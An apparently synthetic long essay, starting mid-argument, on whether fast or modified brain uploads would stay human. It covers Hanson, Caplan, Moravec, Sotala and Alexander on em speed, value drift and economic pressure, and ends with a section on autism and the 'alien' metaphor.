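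Someone could object that feelings depend on more than the states in the model, perhaps on something physical with its own natural pace, such as the electric fields around living neurons. This is an objection to uploading at any speed, because chips produce different fields from neurons however fast they run. Anyone who accepts it should already doubt that an upload running at human speed feels anything.

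The argument also counts against the idea that a fast upload would be wiser than the person it came from. The fast run contains the same mistakes in the same order. If its rival in a negotiation takes an hour to reply, a kilo-em has six weeks to think. That is a big advantage, but the kilo-em will think no better or worse than the original would have if given six weeks.

### Slow people and a slow world

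If a sped-up upload deals with ordinary people instead of living in the simulated town, its friends do not speed up with it. Its inputs therefore change, and the argument no longer guarantees that it will go through the same states.

In conversation, people usually start to answer within about a fifth of a second. To a kilo-em at full speed, that pause would last more than three minutes, and the answer would then arrive at one word every seven minutes. Hanson describes a fast em as living in a world of granite, where it can change almost nothing and has to search for the few things that will move. A slow em lives among something like buzzing insects and has to keep its fingers out of their way. He was comparing ems with each other, but people living among kilo-ems would be in much the same position as the slow em.

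Someone could argue from this that the kilo-em isn't human, because being human partly means living with other people. We eat together, take turns in conversation, and laugh at about the same time. A mind that couldn't do these things with anyone would lack something important, even if its rule f were the same as ours.

However, people have kept human minds through mismatches nearly this large. After a stroke in 1995, the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could communicate only by blinking his left eye. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking when an assistant reached the right letter of the alphabet. An average word took about two minutes, around 300 times slower than speech, yet readers don't doubt that a human being wrote the book. The comparison is imperfect because Bauby could hear other people at normal speed and only his own replies were slow.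 But it suggests that a person can lose most of the normal rhythm of human company and still have a human mind. If slow company does threaten a fast upload's humanity, the threat probably comes from its effects over years.

Hanson expected in 1994 that an upload with no connection to the world would go crazy or try to kill itself. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern Branwen considers a milder case from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people live through a year in a chamber while one day passes outside, and nothing can go in or out until the door opens at the end of that day. Branwen compares the chamber to an exceptionally harsh prison and finds surprisingly few uses for it. Even scholars would get little from it, because they rely on others to tell them that an idea is wrong or that another field solved the problem long ago. Someone working alone can easily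 waste a month on a mistaken approach, and in the chamber could waste the whole year. A group would do somewhat better, but its members can still talk each other into mistakes.

Branwen thinks an upload would avoid most of these problems. It could exchange messages with the outside world, although a web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes at the chamber's speed, and 17 minutes for a kilo-em. It could do something else while it waited, or slow itself down to match the outside world. Unlike the people in the chamber, it wouldn't grow old.

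Those options matter a great deal because of Amdahl's law, which Branwen borrows from computing. When you speed up one part of a job, the other parts limit how soon you finish. Suppose a woman has a project that needs 90 hours of her own thought and 10 hours of waiting for other people. As a kilo-em she does the thinking in under six minutes of clock time, but the other people still take 10 hours, so she finishes only about ten times sooner. Those 10 hours last 417 days for her. Unless she finds other work, slows down or switches herself off, she will spend more than 99 percent of her time waiting.

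Much depends on when she runs fast. She could do a full day's work in 29 seconds each morning and spend the rest of the day at human speed with her family, who would see more of her than most families see of a working member. If she ran at full speed throughout her husband's eight-hour working day, she would live through eleven months between seeing him in the morning and seeing him that evening.

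She could also have company. Hanson expects ems to cluster at a few common speeds so that they can deal with one another, and in one of his cities she would have friends, colleagues, lovers and rivals who are also kilo-ems and talk at her pace. Her relations with them could be as human as ours. She would be cut off only from people who run at a different speed, including everyone with a biological brain. Hanson thinks the speeds would form a class system with the fastest ems at the top.

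### The first minute and the 999,999th

In the 2013 LessWrong argument about uploads, one participant was less sure than Wei Dai that an upload separated in this way would go on caring about humanity. The participant thought their own altruism might depend on empathy, which might break down in a mind that could no longer relate to people.

Someone replied that an altruistic person would wake up as an altruistic upload and would still be one after the first minute. From then on, the upload's surroundings would change it only if the same experiences would have changed the original. The worried participant accepted this but didn't see how it helped, because by the 999,999th minute value drift would have taken over, gradually changing what the upload cared about in ways it did not choose in advance. The participant would try to prevent this first thing on waking, and thought there might be little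 time to do it.

Both seem right. The reply applies the argument of the simulated town to values: the same mind with the same inputs ends up caring about the same things. But no human has ever had the inputs a kilo-em would get among slow people, so we don't know how the original would have responded to them.

A mind reaches the 999,999th minute after about 1.9 years of experience. For a kilo-em, this takes less than 17 hours by the clock. If it wakes at six in the evening, it reaches that minute before lunch the next day, when its friends have had one dinner and one night's sleep.

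Values are unlikely to change much in 1.9 years. Most people who spend two years abroad come home caring about roughly what they cared about before, and so do many who spend two years in prison. Longer periods are more worrying. If a friend checked on the kilo-em once a week, it would live through 19 years between visits. Within a few months it would have lived longer than any human ever has, and nobody knows what that does to a human mind. In 1994 Hanson guessed that uploads might go crazy in some unknown way after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, or just become less and less able to learn. In *The Age of Em* he expects that within a few centuries they will become too inflexible to compete.

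A slow upload would eventually reach the same ages as a fast one. If a thousand years of experience would turn a human mind into something else, the experience causes the change, and speed only makes it happen sooner. At high speed, the people who knew the upload would still be alive to see the change, but they would have very little time to notice it and object.

Another participant gave a reason to expect uploads to care less about people over time. They asked whether you would still feel altruistic if the whole world were like a party where you were stuck with guests so dull that you could predict every word. The participant had in mind uploads with raised intelligence, but a kilo-em waiting seven minutes for each word might feel much the same. Someone replied that they would prefer boring people not to suffer either, and could not see why moving to a computer would change that.

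This is a good answer, but an incomplete one. A parent can find a toddler tedious and still mind whether the child is in pain. A third participant recalled loving some alphabet blocks as a child and losing interest after learning to picture all the arrangements. If an upload cares about people because they interest it, it may lose interest in them too. A faithful copy of a kind person should start out caring about people for their own sake, and boredom needn't change that. But the kindness might fade after a few decades with little contact to sustain it.

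### Would people become opaque to uploads?

The sociologist Steve Fuller raised a similar worry in a review of *The Age of Em*, which Hanson quoted and answered on his blog. Fuller observed that in Hanson's picture, ems keep their original humanity and treat people kindly because the two share an ancestry. But humans also share an ancestry with other apes, and language let them set themselves apart from the rest of nature. Fuller argued that once ems had developed far enough on their own, they might find it hard to relate to human needs and become negligent, and people might be as opaque to them as other primates are to us.

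Hanson replied that people identify with their past more easily than with their future. He said that only about half of those who imagine stepping into the *Star Trek* transporter think the person who steps out is them, but nearly everyone who imagines stepping out thinks the person who stepped in was them. He concluded that biological humans are more likely to disown ems than the reverse. He expected the two groups to live together much as retired and working people do now, under the same laws and financial institutions. But he conceded that with enough change, ems could come to see biological humans more as we see animals, even if both spoke the same language.

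Hanson expects the age of em to last a year or two, which a kilo-em, running a thousand times faster than a human, would experience as one or two thousand years. A gap that long doesn't always prevent understanding. Cicero's letters about his daughter's death are slightly more than two thousand years old, and modern readers have no trouble seeing what he felt. But people who understand their ancestors don't always respect them, and Hanson expects ems to look on humans with nostalgia and gratitude but "not so much respect".

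Speed alone would not make people hard for a kilo-em to understand. A half-second frown would seem to last about eight minutes, too slow for the kilo-em to see as a movement. But it could record a friend for ten minutes and play the recording back a thousand times faster, and she would look and sound normal. It would understand her as well as it ever had, though it couldn't interrupt her. If kilo-ems stopped understanding people, it would be because they had stopped bothering to watch, or because their own way of life had become too different.

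Delay could cause that difference. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson quotes the engineer Keith Henson, who asked how much delay a society can stand before it splits into smaller ones and suggested that the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed. Henson was thinking of delays caused by the speed of light, but these are short for kilo-ems on Earth, because a message can go round the planet in a little over two of their minutes. They wait much longer for people. If a person takes an hour to answer an email, the kilo-em waits six weeks, about as long as a letter could take to cross the Roman Empire.

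### Speed and the appearance of mind

Fuller's worry is about how people would look to fast uploads. Psychologists have some evidence about how fast things look to people.

In the first of four studies in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007), 240 people rated animals, plants and a rock for how fast each moves and how much of a mind it appears to have. The more a target's rated speed differed from that of humans, the less mind people saw in it. The correlations in the three groups were −0.50, −0.44 and −0.63. Among the animals, closeness to human speed predicted the mind ratings, but brain weight did not. People know a lot about cats and houseflies besides their speed, however, so this study proves little by itself.

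In the second study, 63 students watched films of unfamiliar targets, namely robots, moving shapes and action figures. The targets moved at a roughly human pace, at 7 to 45 percent of that pace, or at 2.5 to 8 times it. The students rated them as more conscious, intelligent and deliberate at the human pace than at the slower or faster speeds. They gave the fast films the lowest ratings, and the researchers suggested this might be because the fastest movements looked automatic.

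In the third study, 49 students watched people walk along a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at about 0.7, 1.35 or 2 metres per second. They credited the people walking at the ordinary middle speed with the most mind and, this time, the slow walkers with the least.

The fourth study is the most relevant to uploads. Each of 94 students saw a cartoon of a purple blob oozing down a street and eating objects in its path. Between versions, the researchers changed only the speed of the cartoon people near the blob, to about a third of the original or a little over three times it. The students saw more mind in the blob when the people moved at its pace. The effect was small and right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, so the study needs repeating. If the effect is real, people judge how much mind something has partly by comparing its speed with that of whoever is nearby.

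A later undergraduate thesis, Zhuzha's *Attributing Mind to Others* (2011), found no such effect when the walkers stayed within the normal range of human speeds. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler did find an effect in *Timescale Halo* (2014), but explained it differently. They pointed out that the original ratings had covered only desirable traits, such as intelligence. Scheming also takes a mind, so if people really see less mind in a fast walker, they should also see less scheming.

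Ninety-six students watched the Cambridge films and rated the walkers on good and bad traits, using a scale from 1 to 7. Walkers at normal speed scored highest on the good traits, with 4.59 against 4.24 for slow walkers and 4.12 for fast ones. They also scored lowest on the bad traits, with 3.92 against 4.21 for slow walkers and 4.46 for fast ones. The students apparently liked the normal walkers better and rated everything else accordingly. The fast walkers seemed just as smart as the normal ones, but much less patient and helpful, and more irritable and scheming.

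The fast walkers moved at about one and a half times normal speed and the fastest films ran at eight times, so nobody has tested anything close to a kilo-em's thousand times. People would also deal with a kilo-em through messages or a figure on a screen rather than watch it walk, and it could choose how fast to answer. An instant reply might seem automatic, like the movements in the fast films, even though the kilo-em had thought about it for a quarter of an hour. The same reply might seem thoughtful if the kilo-em waited a few seconds before sending it.

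First impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether a fast upload is human. In the blob study, people's judgement changed although the blob had not, and by the argument about the simulated town, the same could happen with an upload. The later study suggests that people may readily accept that a fast upload is clever but still find it cold and calculating. They would then be making the mistake of calling it inhuman as an accusation when they had observed only its speed.

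A faithful copy would probably have the same bias. If people judge speed against those around them, a kilo-em that lived among other kilo-ems would treat their pace as normal and see biological people as too slow. The students thought the slow walkers seemed patient, but also lonely, nervous and not very helpful.

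## A mind altered after copying: parts replaced, or copies selected for work

A fast copy follows the same rule f as the brain it came from. In the 2013 LessWrong argument, the participant who preferred that even boring people not suffer (the agnostic) warned that such copies are easily confused with augmented minds, whose rule has changed. The agnostic did not expect their own values to survive a large increase in intelligence, whether in a computer or in a brain.

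The participant who had compared the world to a dull party asked why anyone should bother with the distinction, since most uploads, if not all, would be augmented anyway. This is a prediction about what people would do with uploads, so the distinction holds even if the prediction is right. But in that case, faithful copies would be rare or would not stay faithful for long.

An upload might augment itself by replacing parts of its mind with better ones. Or employers might choose which people to copy and then adjust the copies for work.

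### From a harness to a bodiless mind

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec described replacing a person's parts step by step. In his example, a woman wears a harness that controls everything she senses and measures everything she does. The harness connects her to a distant robot that turns its head when she turns hers, and she feels as if she were where the robot is. She can also connect to a simulated body in a simulated place. As her own senses fade, she wires her nerves straight into the electronics. She then no longer needs most of her body, so she discards it and lives as a brain in a vat with a choice of rented bodies.

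Eventually her brain starts to fail too. She replaces each failing part with an electronic one that works at least as well, until no living tissue remains. Moravec thinks her thoughts and awareness would continue throughout.

She still has a simulated body, and Moravec thinks she needs one at this stage. He reports that people floating in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and concludes that a human mind needs at least the illusion of a body. But maintaining that illusion takes memory and computing time, which she has to earn in competition with artificial intelligences. They handle data directly, while she has to picture her accounts as gold coins and other programs as animals or demons. Moravec compares her to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins.

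So she economises by dropping the simulated body, along with the parts of her mind that interpret raw sensation, and installing simpler programs that have roughly the same effect on her experience. She still sees colours and faces, but only in as much detail as she would notice. The artificial intelligences still outperform her, so she buys programs from them to replace some of her innermost mental processes, and later she buys more. In the end nothing about her thinking shows that she ever had a body. Moravec admires the clarity and breadth of this bodiless mind, but says it "could in no sense be considered any longer human". The closest example he could find in 1992 was a chess program, which has no information about wooden pieces or a staring opponent.

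"In no sense" is a little too strong. The bodiless mind isn't a member of *Homo sapiens*, and it has little human psychology left. But if it is self-aware and reasons better than we do, it may well be a person. It might also be humane, although Moravec expects such minds to care about human concerns about as much as we care about those of bacteria.

### What a run of small steps can prove

Each of these steps can look harmless. The harness is like a very good pair of glasses, the electronic parts do what the dying neurons did, and the purchased programs just help her earn a living. It is tempting to conclude that she must still be human at the end:

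1. She is human before the first replacement.
2. No single replacement turns a human mind into a non-human one.
3. So she is human after the last replacement.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because taking away one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. The argument works equally well in reverse. A mind like a chess program isn't human. If no single replacement changes whether a mind is human, then undoing the replacements one at a time never makes it human either, so she wasn't human to begin with. Premise 2 would therefore support two opposite conclusions, and we shouldn't rely on it for either. Evolution is a real example of such a series. Each of your ancestors belonged to the same species as her mother, but about 400 million years ago your ancestors were fish.

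So we can't tell from the gradual path whether the bodiless mind is human. We have to look at the mind itself. But because the change was gradual, there may be no particular day on which the woman stopped being human, which makes it hard to name the point at which humanity is lost.

The steps also look harmless for different reasons. In *Uploading*, the critic John Filiss summarises a test from Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon simulates a small piece of a patient's brain and gives the patient a button that switches the simulation on in place of the tissue. The patient lets the surgeon remove the tissue only after pressing the button enough times to be sure that it makes no difference. This is a sensible test for electronic parts that copy neurons, but the woman who buys a program from the artificial intelligences wants it to make a difference. Because the early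 replacements preserve the rule f and the later ones change it, someone can accept all the early ones, as Chalmers does in his neuron-by-neuron thought experiment, and still reject the later ones.

Even replacements that pass the test can add up to a large change. Suppose each one preserves 99.9 percent of some trait, such as her patience. She would never notice one replacement, but after a thousand she would have about 37 percent of her patience left, and after five thousand less than 1 percent. The button would not reveal this, because it compares each stage only with the one before.

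An upload could use a better test. She could save a copy of herself before the first purchase, wake it every few years, and ask what it thought of her. Nobody can do this with their 18-year-old self. If the copy were appalled, this wouldn't prove that she had changed for the worse, since many 18-year-olds would be appalled by a life they will be content with at 50. But the changes would not have affected the copy's judgment.

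Filiss thinks the bodiless mind is a problem for Moravec, who defends "pattern identity", the theory that a person is the pattern of processes in a brain and not the material. Filiss quotes the passage about the mind that is no longer human and remarks, "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." This is unfair to the theory, which implies that a person can survive a change of material without implying that she can survive a change of pattern. But the remark is a reasonable warning to someone who uploads in order to live for ever. If she then has to trade away her mind to pay for the computer, she may not get what she wanted.

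### Twice as intelligent, ten times as intelligent

By then she might no longer want it. The agnostic in the 2013 argument guessed that doubling their intelligence overnight would give them radically different values within a few hours, and that a tenfold increase would give them values their present self couldn't understand.

The pessimist, who had described the dull party, agreed but was sure that the new values, whatever they were, would not include concern for humanity. The pessimist neither loved nor hated individual insects because they were too far beneath a person, and expected an augmented mind to see people the same way.

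The agnostic replied that if they remembered having been an insect, and believed that insects could reliably become people, they would care about insects far more than they did now. An augmented upload would be in a similar position, since it would once have been human and would know that other humans could become like it.

The pessimist doubted that the altered mind would remember being human in a way that mattered. It might remember this as we would remember being newborn, with dull senses, a few basic desires and nothing worth keeping. It might also see human beings as interchangeable, as the pessimist saw bananas. The agnostic replied that some adults value their own childhood blanket, or one particular goldfish. The agnostic considered their own mother no more valuable than a random stranger, but wanted her to go on living because she was their mother.

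Even without this reply, the comparison with insects is weaker than it first looks, because we have never been insects and can't ask them what they want. Babies are a closer case. The agnostic pointed out that they were much more intelligent than a five-day-old infant but still preferred it not to suffer, and cared much more when they thought about a specific infant. The pessimist answered that evolution gave people a strong drive to care about babies, which an augmented mind might lack. That is possible, but someone would have to remove or weaken the drive, and greater intelligence alone would not obviously do that.

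The agnostic also pointed out that if the new values are incomprehensible to us, as the pessimist claimed, we can't be confident about what they leave out. The pessimist replied that an augmented mind could value almost anything, so the chance that it would value any one thing, such as ordinary humans, is tiny. The agnostic accepted this only if the new values are uncorrelated with the old ones.

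This condition is doubtful. The builders of an augmented upload would start with a particular person, who already cares about people, and change some of what she can do, rather than choose values at random. A ten-year-old understands far more than she did at two and wants many new things, but she usually still loves her parents. Evolution shaped that development, however, and nothing would have shaped an overnight change to an upload. The agnostic allowed that a modest improvement, such as a larger short-term memory, might leave values unchanged, but did not expect values and intelligence to be cleanly separable in general.

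The reply about insects does not settle the matter in humanity's favour either. People who grew up poor and became rich all remember poverty, but some are generous to the poor and others despise them. So memory makes concern possible but does not guarantee it. The agnostic claimed only this, and thought that augmented minds might value humans above everything else, value paperclips, or promptly switch themselves off.

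### Constraints that keep people human

Moravec's upload could refuse to buy any programs. Kaj Sotala argues in *Technology will destroy human nature* that refusing would not help for long, because others would buy them and outcompete those who refused.

His model is an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, so the short strands took over because they copied themselves fastest. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Biologists call the result Spiegelman's monster.

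Sotala thinks that human nature has survived so far because people live under constraints that make it useful. He lists six that technology might remove, roughly from the least serious to the most:

| Constraint | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the best way to pursue all their desires, or has the willpower to follow it | Every situation has one reasonable action, and people no longer experience free will |
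| Minds are separate | People link their brains and share memories until no individuals remain |
| People cannot edit their desires | They make themselves permanently satisfied and do little else |
| Nobody can design a superintelligent machine | Machines that ignore human life outcompete those that protect it |
| People have to do their own thinking | They hand over one mental task after another to programs that feel nothing, until no experience is left |
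| Nobody can copy the best workers | The copies best suited to work fill the world, even if the work is drudgery |

If the fourth constraint were lost, the machines would replace people rather than change human minds. Losing any of the other five could change what people are like, and the separateness of minds may matter most to human psychology as we know it. Gossip, jealousy, promises, privacy and surprise presents all depend on one person not knowing what another is thinking. Two people who merged completely could lose all of these even if nobody removed any of their emotions.

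Editable desires have the same problem as Moravec's purchases. Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and edits her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing to her, so she edits a little more. She approves of every edit, but after the first, the person approving has already been changed by the previous one.

Sotala doubts that anyone could stop the process. He mentions Bostrom's proposal for a "singleton", a single authority powerful enough to control how minds evolve, but expects all such efforts to fail. This seems too pessimistic, because his main example is extreme. Spiegelman's RNA had only one thing to do, and the experimenter supplied everything else. Organisms in most environments have to do more. Sotala's other example, a fish that loses its sight after thousands of years in a dark cave, keeps nearly everything else that makes it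 a fish. How much of itself a mind would lose therefore depends on how much of a human mind is useless for its work.

### A thousand people, copied

Hanson thinks most of it is useful. He expects employers to copy the most productive people in enormous numbers. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he imagines about 1,000 original brains, each copied into a clan of perhaps billions or trillions of ems. These ems would work extremely hard, but he thinks they would still have friends, lovers and quarrels.

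Caplan disagrees with this picture. In July 2016 he predicted that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He thinks sympathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another, and that neither most people nor the law would see ems as human. In another Econlib (2016) post he expected people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals and more like characters in a video game.

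Humans would at first decide whose brain to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and with no moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests. Caplan thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know what each worker can do. Copying would remove that reason, because an employer could make a few dozen copies of someone, give them life-or-death incentives, and see how much they achieved. The employer could then demand as much from every other copy and torture those that fell short. If employers had copied only docile people, they would have little reason to fear a rebellion.

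Caplan had asked in an earlier Econlib post why employers wouldn't mostly copy "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, ems would differ little in practice from other artificial intelligence, and he thought it silly to discuss ems' love lives.

Hanson answered in several posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he agreed that competition would favour the most productive workers, but said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. None of the dozens of articles he had used on what makes workers productive suggested that robot-like workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. He then read up on slavery for *The Future of Slavery* and found that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves with artisan skills and for those guaranteed not to run away, but he found no data on docility.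 Psychologists class docility with passivity, which is associated mostly with neuroticism, somewhat with agreeableness, and with a lack of openness. Of these, he thought only agreeableness suggested higher productivity in most jobs.

He also pointed out, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will.

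Caplan replied to the evidence about modern jobs that employers rarely use pain today because free workers would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. So studies of free workers can't rule out slavery. But supervision would be harder than Caplan suggests. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, noted that a human owner who checked on ordinary ems once a day would see them only every three or four of their years, about as often as the owner of a sailing ship saw a crew on the longest voyages. Top em managers would do millennia of work between checks. McCluskey expected companies that kept such managers under close human control to lose to companies that gave them more discretion.

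The dispute about personality affected much of the book. Caplan had said that if he was right, at least 90 percent of its details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan judged 80 percent of the details there wrong. Hanson reviewed these verdicts, set aside four he thought were misreadings or beside the point, and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19. Half of those 12 came from Caplan's assumption that ems would have no personality "in a human sense" and so would never disagree with one another or make excuses.

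Hanson has the stronger case here, for a reason that neither he nor Caplan gives. Caplan compares ems to farm animals that people have bred for docility. Breeding can produce animals more docile than any in the original population, because each generation brings new combinations of genes. This is how people turned wolves into lapdogs. Copying adds no new variation, so if employers searched all eight billion people for the most docile worker and made a trillion copies of her, every copy would start out exactly as docile as she is, which is still within the human range. A world full of such ems would be dull and perhaps horrible, but each of them would have as much human personality as a real person. To make ems more docile than any human, employers would have to change the copies.

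Slavery wouldn't make ems any less human either. Enslaved people have always had human personalities, though slaveholders found it convenient to deny this. Caplan's plan also needs ems to have much of human psychology, since a threat of death or torture works only on a mind that responds as if afraid. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he can say they would only act afraid. But even then, an em that works desperately to avoid pain wouldn't be much like a robot.

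Caplan may still be right that people would treat ems as things. If so, people would refuse to call ems human while ems were still faithful copies of human beings. That refusal would let employers do what they liked with ems, and any loss of personality would come afterwards.

### Drugs, reward centres and breaks

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks employers would change the copies. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he accepts that ems would begin as recognisable people and asks how competition would then change them. Hanson allows for small tweaks, including one that would suppress an em's interest in sex, perhaps with a switch to turn it back on. Alexander notes that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he expects the change to come almost as soon as the age of em begins.

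Two other tweaks worry him more. The first is a simulated stimulant. Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they are addictive and hard on the body. An em has no body, and its owner could restore it from a backup if anything went wrong, so an employer might give every worker a stimulant that acted only on the useful parts of the brain. The second is direct control of the brain's reward centre. An em that controlled its own would not need leisure. If its employer had control instead, Alexander thinks its condition would be worse than slavery. With both tweaks, workers might never think, or want to think, about anything except their task.

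Alexander sees this as part of a larger process and gives the example of a company that makes car batteries. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customer wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the workers with robots and the inventor and executive with algorithms. Banks run by algorithms then replace the shareholders, and the company ends up selling batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials to other such companies. Each change makes the company more efficient, but the resulting economy grows without benefiting anyone. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the philosopher Nick Land. He expects ems to become "effectively inhuman" parts of it that would not fall in love.

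He isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they wouldn't be doing anything interesting with their consciousness, but he doesn't quite say that competition would remove conscious thought. Bostrom's scenario, in which people hand over their thinking to unconscious programs one task at a time, goes further. Hanson had told a reader of Caplan's blog that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be cut out with the rest still working. The reader replied that anyone who could emulate a whole brain would surely understand it well enough to find one. This doesn't follow, since an emulation requires only the wiring and the local rules. But if consciousness depends on the same processes as careful thought, competition might not be able to remove one without the other.

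In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's main reply is that employers benefit from the parts of human life Alexander expects them to strip out. Workers who take breaks get more done. Letting the mind wander helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help them form relationships, which matter at work. Our ancestors kept these traits because they helped them compete, so Hanson thinks ems would repair and repurpose them instead of starting again. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the sort of person an em economy would copy as he is.

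This is a good reply about the first ems, but it doesn't apply much beyond them. *The Age of Em* estimates that a worker loses about 0.1 percent of her performance per minute of work and recovers 1 percent per minute of rest, so she needs to spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks. But Alexander, drawing on the book, describes a way to avoid giving most ems longer rests. One em takes a holiday every day, and each morning its owner makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, and 99.9 percent of the ems are at work at any moment. They still need rest as ordinary humans do, but hardly any of them will ever get it again.

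The tweaks would also improve. Alexander notes that researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of identical copies and reload any that died. Kilo-em researchers would have centuries of their own time for this, and a financial reason to do it. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that if someone modified an em to do the same work with 10 percent less processing, its copies could take over an industry, and the inventors could live on a share of the copies' wages. Hanson offers no "long term assurances", and his claim that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive covers only the early em era, so he and Alexander may disagree mainly about how long that era would last.

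Alexander expects employers to leave ems "lobotomized and drugged". In the twentieth century, surgeons lobotomised tens of thousands of people, many of whom lost much of their initiative and feeling. We think of them as human beings whom doctors harmed. They belonged to the species, so we can be sure they were human without measuring how much of their personality survived. An upload can't be called human on that basis. If its employer removed its capacity for love, boredom and idle thought, someone who still wanted to call it human would have to point to something else, such as what remained of its mind or the person it used to be.

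## Autism, a human way of thinking that has been called alien

Nobody has met an upload, so arguments about whether one would be human rely on imagined cases. Autism provides a real case for comparison. Autistic people are human whatever anyone discovers about how they think, yet for decades parents, campaigners, philosophers and autistic people themselves have compared autism to being an alien or living among aliens.

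Autism is a lifelong condition that affects how people communicate, relate to others and perceive their surroundings. Clinicians diagnose it from social and communication difficulties together with repetitive behaviour or intense, narrow interests. Many autistic people are also unusually sensitive to light, sound or touch. In *The relationship between newspaper reading preferences and attitudes towards autism*, Dickinson and Karaminis (2025) estimate that about 1 to 3 percent of people are autistic.

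Autistic people differ a great deal from one another. People often speak of an autism spectrum, which suggests a line from mild to severe. In a 2006 review for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking objected that autism varies in at least three dimensions (language, social difficulty and the need for order), and he thought we should speak of an autistic space instead. Someone might talk fluently but find any change of plan unbearable, while someone else hardly speaks and copes with change quite well.

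One book Hacking reviewed was by Kamran Nazeer, who had attended a small school for autistic children in New York and later went looking for his classmates. Nazeer had become a policy analyst for the British government. One classmate wrote speeches for American senators but spoke in a flat voice. Another was a bicycle courier who sometimes rode for miles with his eyes shut, and a third used puppets to say things he couldn't otherwise say. A fourth, who had lived with her parents, had killed herself. Hacking wondered whether the school had accepted only the most promising pupils, so even this group may have been unusually able. Some autistic people never speak, and some need care all their lives.

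Neurodiversity is the view that conditions such as autism are variations in human minds and not only disorders. People who hold this view can still think that a child who can't speak is disabled and needs a lot of help. They reject the idea that a typical mind is the standard and an autistic mind is a faulty version of it. In 2006 Hacking summarised the movement's message as "we are all right, we are just different from you", and told readers not to forget the people who barely manage to compensate for their difficulties. His warning about whom the movement might overlook is fair, but it isn't an objection to the view itself, because a severe disability doesn't put anyone outside the range of human minds.

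### Who is on Mars

Temple Grandin is an autistic animal scientist known for improving the treatment of cattle in American slaughterhouses. In the early 1990s she told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that much of the time she felt like "an anthropologist on Mars", and he used the phrase as the title of an essay and then a book. She said she understood simple, strong emotions, but subtler ones and the games people play baffled her. So she had studied people, and she kept a mental library of how they had behaved to help her predict what they would do next.

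In Grandin's comparison, she is the human being and everyone else is a Martian.

Dinishak (2021), in *Autistic autobiography and hermeneutical injustice*, quotes a 1992 piece in which Jim Sinclair, an autistic activist, asked other people to recognise that "we are equally alien to each other". The following year, in "Don't Mourn for Us", Sinclair addressed parents who were grieving because their child was autistic. Sinclair told them that autism affects every experience and thought a person has, and is not a shell with a normal child trapped inside. On this view, nobody could remove autism and leave the same person behind, so parents who wish that their child were not autistic are wishing for a different child.

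Sinclair accepted that parents' grief was real but thought they were grieving for a child they had expected, who had never existed. Sinclair thought they should mourn that child away from their autistic child. Sinclair suggested they think of the autistic child as an alien who had landed in their lives by accident, stranded without parents of its own kind, and who needed someone to look after it.

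Cure Autism Now, an American charity, used aliens differently in an advertisement that Hacking (2009) describes in *Humans, aliens & autism*. Ominous music plays and a worried young father says, "Imagine that aliens were stealing one in every two hundred children." Hacking recognised in this the old myth of the changeling, in which trolls take a baby from its cot at night and leave one of their own.

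Sinclair and the charity both wanted to help parents, but they disagreed about which child is real. In the advertisement, the real child has been stolen, and the boy at the breakfast table is at best what was left behind. This gives parents a reason to fight for a cure. Sinclair's essay holds that the boy at the table is the only child there has ever been, which is a reason for parents to get to know him.

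Hacking had used the image himself. In his 2006 review he wrote that a child with severe autism is "somehow not there", and that the dreadful thing about the condition is that "your child is an alien". He expected parents to be angry. Alex Fox, a reader in Leeds, replied that Hacking had listed only negative characteristics, as though every autistic child had all of them and no good ones. Jonathan Green of the University of Manchester wrote that autistic children are no more alien than children with other severe developmental disabilities. He said that parents and an autistic child can become deeply alienated from each other, but that parents can reverse this by learning to communicate differently.

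Green's letter distinguishes being alienated from being an alien. Alienation happens between two people, and either may be able to change it, whereas being an alien is supposed to be a fact about one of them. By 2009 Hacking was writing that he was far from regarding autistic people as aliens, and he called it a substantial human achievement that others were making room for them.

### What people expect to see in a face

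Hacking's 2009 essay is mainly about people who are not autistic. Aliens are almost by definition not human, so he thought that what people call alien would show what they think being human means. He expected this to be something so familiar that nobody notices it.

Hacking's answer draws on Wolfgang Köhler, a psychologist who observed in 1929 that people's behaviour is very often a good picture of what is going on inside them. You usually see a friend's sadness in her eyes or hear it in her voice, without having to work it out from evidence. You can also see whether someone holding a drink is about to sip it or hand it to you. Hacking called these everyday cases "Köhler's phenomena".

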